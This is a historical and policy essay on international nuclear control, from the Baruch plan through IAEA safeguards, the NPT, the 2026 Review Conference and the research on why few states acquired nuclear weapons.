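The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreign geologists travel through a closed country and map its deposits while the United States went on making bombs. The Americans would stop only when "an adequate system for control" was in full operation. If the plan broke down before then, they would still have their bombs and would know much more about Soviet territory. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process partway through and lose little.

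Gromyko's proposal shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its whole stock, still fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, before any control system existed. The United States had been sending its soldiers home since the war ended, and Bush had warned that without the bomb the larger Soviet army would have the advantage. The Soviet negotiators acknowledged that nothing could guarantee that a second treaty, on control, would follow the first. In July 1946, Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

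Both governments could have taken intermediate steps. The United States could have stopped making bombs at the outset while keeping those it had, or named a date for giving them up. Acheson's committee deliberately left open whether production should stop at the outset, and Baruch never gave a date. Gromyko could have offered early access to Soviet mines in exchange. Neither government seriously tried such a bargain, so nobody knows whether it could have worked.

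### The vote of December 1946 and what followed

The Commission first asked its scientists whether control was possible. They found no technical reason to think it was impossible, but declined to judge whether governments would accept it. The Soviet scientist called even this conclusion "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the facts had come from the Americans, who were still keeping many others secret.

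On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted on a report that largely followed the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were understood as a refusal, and an agreement on atomic weapons would have been useless without the Soviet Union. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent the subject back. For another year the majority drew up detailed rules, including a system of search warrants for suspected secret plants. The Soviet Union gave a little ground, accepting periodic inspection of declared plants but not resident inspectors. Its proposals barely covered undeclared plants. At one point the delegates argued over the word "destruction". The Soviet delegate wanted the bombs destroyed. The American delegate pointed out that the dangerous part of a dismantled bomb was the fuel, which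 both sides wanted to keep for peaceful use, so the question was who would control it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

In May 1948 the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's work. The General Assembly then approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but its approval was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Assembly suspended the talks that November and dissolved the Commission in January 1952.

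### Why it failed

Stalin had sped up the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. The plan would have stopped that programme before it produced anything, leaving the Soviet Union without a bomb or the knowledge of how to make one. The Americans would have given up their bombs but kept their experience of making them. This imbalance explains much of the Soviet refusal. The programme's rapid progress can explain why the refusal lasted but not why it began, because Gromyko rejected the plan months before the reactor ran.

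The Americans misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Bush and Conant had told the government in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to catch up. Groves said 20, and Byrnes came away from his dealings with the Russians believing that they knew very little. An administration that expects to be ahead for decades has little reason to offer much for an agreement. The consultants also assured their readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position". The government sold the report containing this assurance to the public for 20 cents, so the Soviets could read it too.

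News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in early 1946 and hardened Congress against sharing atomic information. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that summer, banned the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international controls were working. Soviet secrecy was probably a greater obstacle. The Soviet Union was exhausted by the war and had good reason to hide its weakness from a rival with atomic bombs, but the American plan required it to admit surveyors from the first day.

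It is also doubtful how much either government wanted an agreement by the time the talks began. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviet government did much the same, while trying to learn what it could about the American programme. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection fit this reading. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The consultants seem to have been sincere, but they were no longer in charge by June.

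Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Considering the causes one at a time supports their conclusion. If Baruch had never mentioned the veto, Gromyko would still have objected to international ownership, which he called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". If the Americans had offered to stop making bombs immediately, the Soviet Union would still have had to open its territory. If Stalin had agreed to that, Truman would still have needed the Senate to ratify a treaty that gave away the country's most valued weapon.

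Zaidi and Dafoe wrote the study with artificial intelligence in mind, and several of its lessons are more encouraging than the plan's outcome. A government can adopt a proposal that would normally look naive if a new technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Hard-headed believers in national power may also support the proposal, and it probably cannot become policy without them, but some will back it cynically and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Scientists can shape the proposal but tend to lose control of it. Most of the policymaking in the study was improvised by people with poor information and short-term aims.

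They also warn that this is a single case, with much less evidence on the Soviet side, and that one large shock might have changed the result. This warning is in slight tension with their verdict, and the two are easiest to reconcile if the verdict covers only the negotiations of 1946, when the wartime alliance was already breaking down. The verdict does not show that Bohr was wrong in 1944, because nobody tried what he suggested.

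### Lilienthal's second thoughts

Before he worked on atomic energy, Lilienthal spent 13 years at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that Congress created in 1933. It built dams across one of the poorest regions of the United States to control floods, make electricity and improve farming, all under one management. James Scott had this kind of project in mind when he wrote about high modernism and its faith in expert planning. The Atomic Development Authority had a similar name and would also take charge of a natural resource, put engineers in control of it, and count on the benefits to win people over.

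The consultants' report contains a good deal of high modernism. The consultants believed that anyone who studied the facts as long as they had would reach the same conclusions. They treated the order in which the great powers would give up their advantages as a detail for later negotiation, although it was the main thing the powers disagreed about. Wu faults American policy for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

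In other respects the label fits badly. The consultants warned repeatedly against giving the Authority more power than security required. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and called their plan "a place to begin". They also prepared for the plan to fail, as Scott's planners seldom did, by spreading out the plants in case the whole system collapsed. No government ever carried out the plan, so it did none of the damage Scott described.

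Lilienthal was harder on himself in *Change, Hope, and the Bomb* (1963), where he wrote that the search for a "Grand Solution" to the atomic danger had been an illusion. He and others had assumed that such an extraordinary weapon needed an equally extraordinary remedy. He now put more hope in many smaller, less dramatic steps.

He was right about the politics, but he conceded too much about the design. The consultants had identified a weakness in inspection, and UN ownership addressed it, because any country that had its own enrichment plant would have been in violation simply by having it. The IAEA, the weaker body that governments accepted a decade later, has to inspect plants that belong to the states it is checking.

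## The inspection agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1952 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested atomic bombs, and few people still expected a world body to own the uranium. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. Governments with nuclear material would contribute some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. This material would no longer be available for bombs. Governments could start with small amounts, and they would not first have to agree on a worldwide system of inspection, which diplomats had failed to do in the 1940s.

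Governments founded the agency but never filled its planned bank of fissile material. The IAEA Statute, which took effect in 1957, still contains parts of the original plan. Article IX lets members give the agency fissile material and requires it to spread its stores around the world, so that no country or region holds a large share. The consultants of 1946 had wanted to spread their plants for the same reason. In projects under the agency's supervision, Article XII allows it to demand custody of any surplus plutonium that a state separates, though it must return the plutonium when the state has a peaceful use for it. The IAEA has never used this power. Countries that wanted reactors bought them, with the fuel, directly from the United States, the Soviet Union or another supplier. The agency's only large stock is about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, a reserve for states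 whose suppliers cut them off.

That left inspection, which depended on consent. The agency's inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data", but only within projects and arrangements that a state has agreed to submit. In 1957 a country that built a reactor without outside help did not have to accept IAEA inspection. The agency also had the job of helping to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful use of atomic energy, which its founders put ahead of inspection. Critics have long objected that the same body promotes the technology and polices it. But many poorer states joined for the technical help and would have had little reason to pay for an agency that only carried out inspections.

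The inspectorate started small. The agency's first headquarters was Vienna's Grand Hotel, and *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that staff reached the safeguards department through the laundry room.

### What the treaty exchanged

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection compulsory for most of its members. Its eleven articles, published in full on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divide members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the five permanent members of the Security Council. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of what it has built since. Each of the five can block any amendment to the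 treaty.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The United States can still keep its own bombs on an ally's territory, an arrangement that several other treaty members dislike. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons.

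Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material. A state may therefore take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, under arrangements it must negotiate with the agency. No such state has yet done so, but some are planning nuclear-powered vessels.

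In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. It mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran and many developing countries read it as protecting both, while American governments have usually denied that a specific right to enrich exists. The broader reading fits the text better, because the right covers research, production and use, with no listed exceptions, as long as the state keeps its promise not to make weapons. A country may therefore lawfully own an enrichment plant, which the consultants of 1946 had tried to prevent.

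The first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty had no article on disarmament. States without the bomb insisted on one, which became Article VI. Under it, every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and requires no particular cut. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them. This strengthens the duty, but the Court's opinion was not binding and also set no timetable.

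Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but it doesn't need their approval. North Korea is the only state to have used the clause. Article X also gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. After that, the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been their strongest leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states.

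India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by giving up its bombs. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either. The UN counts 191 parties. It includes North Korea in that total because the members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

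### Declaring the material and keeping watch on it

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state must declare all its nuclear material and give the agency the design of every plant that will hold it. Inspectors check each plant against its design, preferably during construction, while they can still see the pipes. The state keeps accounts of the nuclear material entering and leaving each plant, and the IAEA audits them.

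The purpose of safeguards, according to an NTI tutorial, is the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, the IAEA sets the figure at 75 kilograms of uranium-235. About 1.5 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent contains that amount.

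The sooner a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon, the sooner inspectors have to notice its loss. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) said its goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

In an ordinary power reactor, accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy. Fuel arrives in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, and inspectors count them and check that they give off the right radiation. Between visits, the agency relies on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and on cameras aimed at places such as spent fuel pools. If the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can trust their last measurement, which they call continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they must find and measure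 the material again, which they can do only if the government lets them in. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in June 2026 that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the Iranian plants attacked a year earlier.

Inspectors also take samples of material and swabs of surface dust for laboratories to analyse. A few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

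At the end of each year the IAEA draws conclusions about most states with safeguards agreements in force, usually that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It draws none for some countries with little or no nuclear material, because their old agreements still exempt them from most reporting and inspection. The agency's Board replaced the standard text of these agreements in 2005, but each state must agree to the change.

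The five nuclear-weapon states offer some of their civil plants for inspection under voluntary agreements, and the agency chooses which to visit. Nuclear Engineering International's account of the agency's findings notes that these states may also withdraw material from inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only at particular plants, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009. The inspectors therefore have the least access in the nine countries that have nuclear weapons.

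### How much plutonium could go missing

Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases are much harder to check than reactors. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the plutonium. The operator can't count plutonium in solution, so it has to measure volumes and concentrations, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste.

Accountants deal with this by drawing up a balance over a fixed period, usually a year:

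*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000, ships out 7,950 and finds 520 in stock at the end. The balance is 500 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 520, or 30 kilograms unaccounted for. That would be more than enough for three bombs. But it might be that no plutonium is missing, because every figure in the sum is a measurement with some error.

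If the balance has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the plutonium handled, or 80 kilograms, the calculated figure will fall more than 80 kilograms above or below zero about one year in three, even when no plutonium is missing. A calculated shortfall of 30 kilograms is therefore unremarkable.

The inspectors need a threshold at which to raise an alarm. If they will tolerate a false alarm in one balance out of twenty, they must set it at 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 132 kilograms. But a real loss of 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that the balance can reliably reveal is therefore

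*3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg of plutonium,*

or about 33 significant quantities. If somebody removed exactly one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Catching that loss reliably would require an uncertainty of about 2.4 kilograms in 8,000, or 0.03 percent.

Balancing the books more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 667 kilograms in a month, and if the uncertainty is still 1 percent of that, the detectable loss falls to about 22 kilograms. But a thief could instead take a little each month. When twelve monthly balances are added up, random errors partly cancel, but the error from a scale that always reads slightly high is counted twelve times.

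The example is realistic in size. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. In 2003, Japan reported that about 200 kilograms had gone unaccounted for over a quarter of a century at Tokai, an older and smaller plant. Officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium that had left with the waste, had decayed or had never been in the fuel. Nobody found evidence of theft, but the accounts alone could not have shown whether any plutonium had been stolen.

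Accounting is only one of the barriers. A thief at a large reprocessing plant would also have to get past inspectors, who are present whenever it runs, and the cameras and radiation detectors that cover the routes by which plutonium could leave. These devices can show that nobody used a watched door, but they cannot measure how much plutonium is in the tanks. The consultants of 1946 did not rely on this calculation, but it supports their view that inspectors could not make nationally owned plants of this kind safe. The best defence of the present system is that very few states without nuclear weapons have built such a plant.

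### From a finding to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach, and it "shall report the non-compliance" to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may also cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of equipment, or recommend that the members suspend the state's privileges, but most governments with a secret weapons programme could tolerate those penalties.

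The Board consists of 35 governments, including those with the most advanced nuclear industries. It decides most questions by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. This makes it much easier for the IAEA to declare a violation than for the Security Council to act on one.

The Board decides what counts as non-compliance, so reporting is not automatic despite the words "shall report". In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not make a finding of non-compliance. There was a reasonable case for leniency, since the quantity was tiny and the government cooperated, but South Korea's close alliance with the United States probably also helped. The Board has made formal findings against only six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's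 new government had asked for an inspection to expose what the overthrown communist regime had done.

The Statute sets no deadline for the report either. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but reporting that breach to the Council required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026), which the Board passed fifteen months later, in September 2026. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the text, and it passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China voted against it. They could not stop the Board from referring the case, but they could veto new sanctions in the Council, which is why Al-Monitor described the referral as largely symbolic.

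### The Additional Protocol and the suppliers

Inspection starts from what a state declares. In the original system, inspectors spent nearly all their time at declared plants, checking declared material. They had a right to request special inspections elsewhere, but little information to base a request on. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member in good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites they regularly visited.

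The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to report on much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research on the fuel cycle, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can take environmental samples. A government that wants to hide a plant therefore has to keep several false declarations consistent with one another and with satellite pictures and trade records.

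This gives inspectors some chance of finding a hidden centrifuge plant that ordinary accounting would miss, but it does not let them search wherever they choose. They usually need a question or an inconsistency to justify a visit away from known nuclear sites, and the state can propose another way to resolve it.

Where the Protocol is in force and inspectors have found no sign of trouble after a long evaluation, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It did so for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The EU calls the Protocol indispensable, but it is voluntary, and the holdouts include states with substantial nuclear industries, such as Brazil and Argentina. They can argue that the NPT does not require it, and that the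 nuclear-weapon states are asking others for more without having kept their own promise on disarmament.

Governments have also tried to control the equipment before it reaches a secret plant. Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply. A group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a list of such items in the early 1970s.

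In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters, including France, then outside the NPT, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be especially careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iraq exposed another weakness by buying ordinary industrial goods that were also useful for weapons. In 1992 the group added a list of these dual-use items, such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals. It also made full IAEA safeguards a general condition for selling reactors and fuel.

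The group now has 48 member governments and works by consensus, without a treaty or a means of punishing anyone who breaks its rules. Many developing countries regard it as a cartel that withholds what Article IV promised them. The group damaged its case in 2008 by exempting India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, from the requirement for full safeguards. Supporters of the exemption pointed out that India agreed to open more of its civil reactors to inspection. India nevertheless received much of the civil nuclear trade that other states had given up the bomb to get.

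Export controls can also fail when a smuggler moves production to a country that does not enforce them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and his network had a Malaysian factory make parts for Libya. The controls are still useful because they make a secret programme more expensive, delay it and create records that investigators can trace. They do not stop a determined government that has money and time.

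### What the inspectors have to work with

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, which is 39 percent of the IAEA's regular operating budget of €436.1 million. The IAEA reported visiting more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, so it has an average of about €130,000 a year for each, including the cost of laboratories, computers and headquarters staff.

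About 350 of the agency's roughly 2,500 employees are inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Lilienthal's consultants had expected a single enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge to need nearly that many inspectors. The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA, because Oak Ridge was enormous and nobody had remote cameras then. It still shows that governments eventually agreed to fund a much less intrusive system.

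The agency's budget is not growing with its workload. Member states kept the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in euros, rejecting a proposed 3.8 percent increase for inflation, while the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards continue to rise. Some members also pay late. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget, and in June 2026 the Director General warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without large payments soon, as reported in Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). A member loses its vote only when it falls two full years behind, so the Statute does little to discourage a large contributor from paying some months late.

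### The 2026 Review Conference

Every five years or so, the NPT's members meet to review how well they are meeting its terms. They try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any one member can block it. They last succeeded in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops were occupying. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

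The most visible dispute was over the clause "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and also protested that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

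The clause was close in substance to what Iran had already promised under Article II. But that promise binds a state only while it stays in the treaty, and every member has a right to leave. The word "never" therefore went beyond what the treaty requires of any member. Iran was also the only country named in the disputed paragraph. There was a case for naming it, though, because the Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and it would have been strange for a review of the treaty to be unable to mention the most serious current case.

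The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the draft to the members, which would have forced somebody to block it in public. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the American delegate complained that Iran had held the other members "hostage" and claimed that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. Iran's delegate answered that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked a country without them.

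Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that another dispute might have blocked the document even if Iran had not been an obstacle. To satisfy Russia, Viet had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and a reference to safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, which upset South Korea, Japan and several European states. Elbahtimy (2026), who followed the last day in New York, found in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that even many of the treaty's usual supporters had become indifferent to the weakened draft.

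War and rivalry do not always have this result. By the 1985 conference, Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, and the superpowers' arsenals were near their peak. Chatham House recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to secure an agreed document, because both wanted the treaty to last.

The older complaint is that the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. They quarrelled with one another throughout the conference but cooperated in removing commitments from the text. An early draft called for a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty and a halt to producing material for weapons. It also criticised the expansion of arsenals and affirmed that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final draft dropped all of this and asked the five only for "constructive dialogue", which might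 help future talks. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

The five nuclear-weapon states blame one another. The American delegation pointed to China's growing arsenal and said it had proposed talks among all five. Chinese officials replied that the United States was trying to shift its responsibility onto a country with far fewer weapons. Russia and China regretted that Washington had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to the last American-Russian treaty, and urged it to consider Moscow's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year. Britain and France joined the Americans in calling for talks on transparency and reducing risks.

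A better argument for the nuclear-weapon states is that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. That large reduction is a fair reply to the charge that Article VI has never meant anything, but not to the complaint about the present. The United States and Russia made most of those cuts as the Cold War was ending and in the two decades after it. Now China is adding weapons, France has announced an expansion, and the United States and Russia are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, frustrated non-nuclear states negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

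The importance of the missing document is debatable. The treaty remains in force, inspections continue under agreements that do not depend on review conferences, and several earlier conferences failed without obvious harm. Elbahtimy rejects this argument as "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members' continued willingness to invest in it. He is right that the damage might not show for years. But a document with no commitments on disarmament would have done little to restore that willingness, and agreeing on one might only have hidden the problem until the next conference in 2031.

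The expiry of New START has more immediate consequences. The treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. When it expired in February 2026 without a replacement, the two largest arsenals had no agreed ceiling for the first time since 1972. Either government may still choose to stay within the old limits, but the NPT sets no numerical limit for any of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes. Kimball reported that, as of June 2026, no nuclear-armed states were negotiating with one another to limit or reduce their weapons.

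## Why so few states built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the means to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four states had tested them by then, and nine have them today. Political scientists and historians who have examined the NPT's role give it some of the credit for this low number, and give the American government at least as much. People who want to copy nuclear control, however, usually credit the treaty, its inspectors and the threat of UN sanctions.

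### The forecasts and the count

Kennedy drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier, as Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only four of them ever built one, and not all by that date. McNamara's larger error was to expect that costs would then fall and many more countries would follow.

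Forecasters mostly asked which states could build a nuclear weapon, and Kennedy had reason to stress the danger because he was pressing for a ban on nuclear tests. The difference between the 25 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist therefore doesn't show how many states someone stopped from building the bomb.

A better starting point is the 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, as counted by Bleek (2017) in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* Of these, 17 launched a programme and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Secrecy makes these counts uncertain, and another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches instead of 17. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never built a bomb, but they inherited Soviet ones in 1991 and gave them up in return for economic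 help and security assurances.

More than half of the states that launched a programme ended up with weapons, so an explanation has to account mainly for the states that never started. It also has to account for why fewer states started over time. Nearly a dozen began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following decades, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies the question.

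Technical difficulty explains little of why so few states built the bomb. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that every country able to make atomic weapons had made them, but that soon stopped being true. Sweden, Japan and West Germany had the engineers and industry to build a bomb and did not, while much poorer Pakistan and North Korea succeeded. Difficulty does help to explain why some determined governments failed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that rulers need to leave a bomb project's scientists and managers alone, which many dictators cannot bring themselves to do. Libya, one of A. Q. Khan's customers, had a bomb design and centrifuges but was still far from a weapon when it gave up its program in 2003.

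### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

The NPT could restrain a state in several ways. Inspections let a government see some of what its neighbours are doing, so it has less reason to build a bomb as a precaution. They also make cheating riskier. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American research institute CSIS, adds that domestic politics can help a government keep its promise. It also points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards (North Korea left before its first test).

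States chose whether to join the treaty, and those that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse, so comparing members with non-members can overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons, that half of those 20 will pursue them, and that the treaty has no effect. All 80 uninterested countries sign, and so do 10 of the 20 that want the bomb. Five of the 90 members then pursue weapons, or about 6 percent, compared with five of the 10 non-members, or 50 percent. This ineffective treaty would appear to cut the rate of pursuit by almost nine-tenths.

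Earlier statistical studies disagreed about whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Of 13 studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* collects these results and explains how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on them in 2016. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and used measurable features to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that otherwise looked alike. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

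This removes only the selection bias that comes from differences the researchers could measure. They could not measure how much a government privately wanted the bomb, and governments that want one hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but the desire for a bomb could well be a large factor. CSIS suspects that no statistical method can fully separate the treaty's effect from the motives for joining it. It still considers the study strong evidence if the hidden factors are limited. The direction of the result seems believable, but the nearly sixfold difference is probably an overestimate.

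Some countries also joined the treaty under one government and regretted it under another, or joined because an ally insisted. The treaty may have constrained these countries, since expelling inspectors would have alerted everyone. But pressure from an ally is a different cause of restraint, and its effect is hard to separate from the treaty's in the matched comparison.

### Protection, and the threat to withdraw it

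Protection by a nuclear power is the usual explanation for why Japan and most of NATO did not build the bomb, but it is only part of the reason. A protected country has less need of its own bomb, yet 12 of the 27 states that the United States protected during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway, including some with American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a threatened ally will want a bomb as well as a promise of protection, because no such promise is certain to last. To stop the ally from building a bomb, its protector has to threaten to withdraw protection if the work continues and assure the ally of continued protection if the work ends. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on its protector's army.

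Gerzhoy tested the argument on West Germany between 1954 and 1969, using archives and earlier historians' work. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers and had a formal security guarantee, as well as physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO scheme. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb, and backed away after American threats and assurances. Because the records show that they wanted the weapon, this case avoids the selection problem in the statistical studies. However, it shows the mechanism in only one country.

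In *Article Review 50*, a review of the study, Miller (2016) accepts the main finding but asks how much assurance is enough. West German interest in the bomb revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, so troops and consultation had evidently not been enough. Miller also asks why allies started programmes that the United States was bound to oppose. They probably did so because, until the 1970s, Washington had no reputation for punishing them.

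The NPT gave the United States grounds to object to weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, but both governments gave way because they feared losing American support. President Park Chung-hee began a secret South Korean programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing one of its two divisions from the country, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the security relationship and loans for a power reactor, and South Korea cancelled it in early 1976. South Korea had ratified the NPT the previous year, while the programme was still running. Taiwan, also a treaty member, gave way under similar pressure in the 1970s but later resumed some of the work. It had to shut down the reactor involved in 1988, after one of its nuclear engineers defected to the United States with evidence of the work.

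The Soviet Union held back its own allies in eastern Europe. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) treat this and the American campaign to restrain allies as a joint effort. France and China had become harder for their superpower allies to manage once they had bombs, and neither superpower wanted more of this. Neither wanted to coerce its own friends while its rival indulged others, so they had to act together. In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, policing a few determined states is practical for the superpowers only if most others comply voluntarily, so the states that never wanted a bomb help make the system work.

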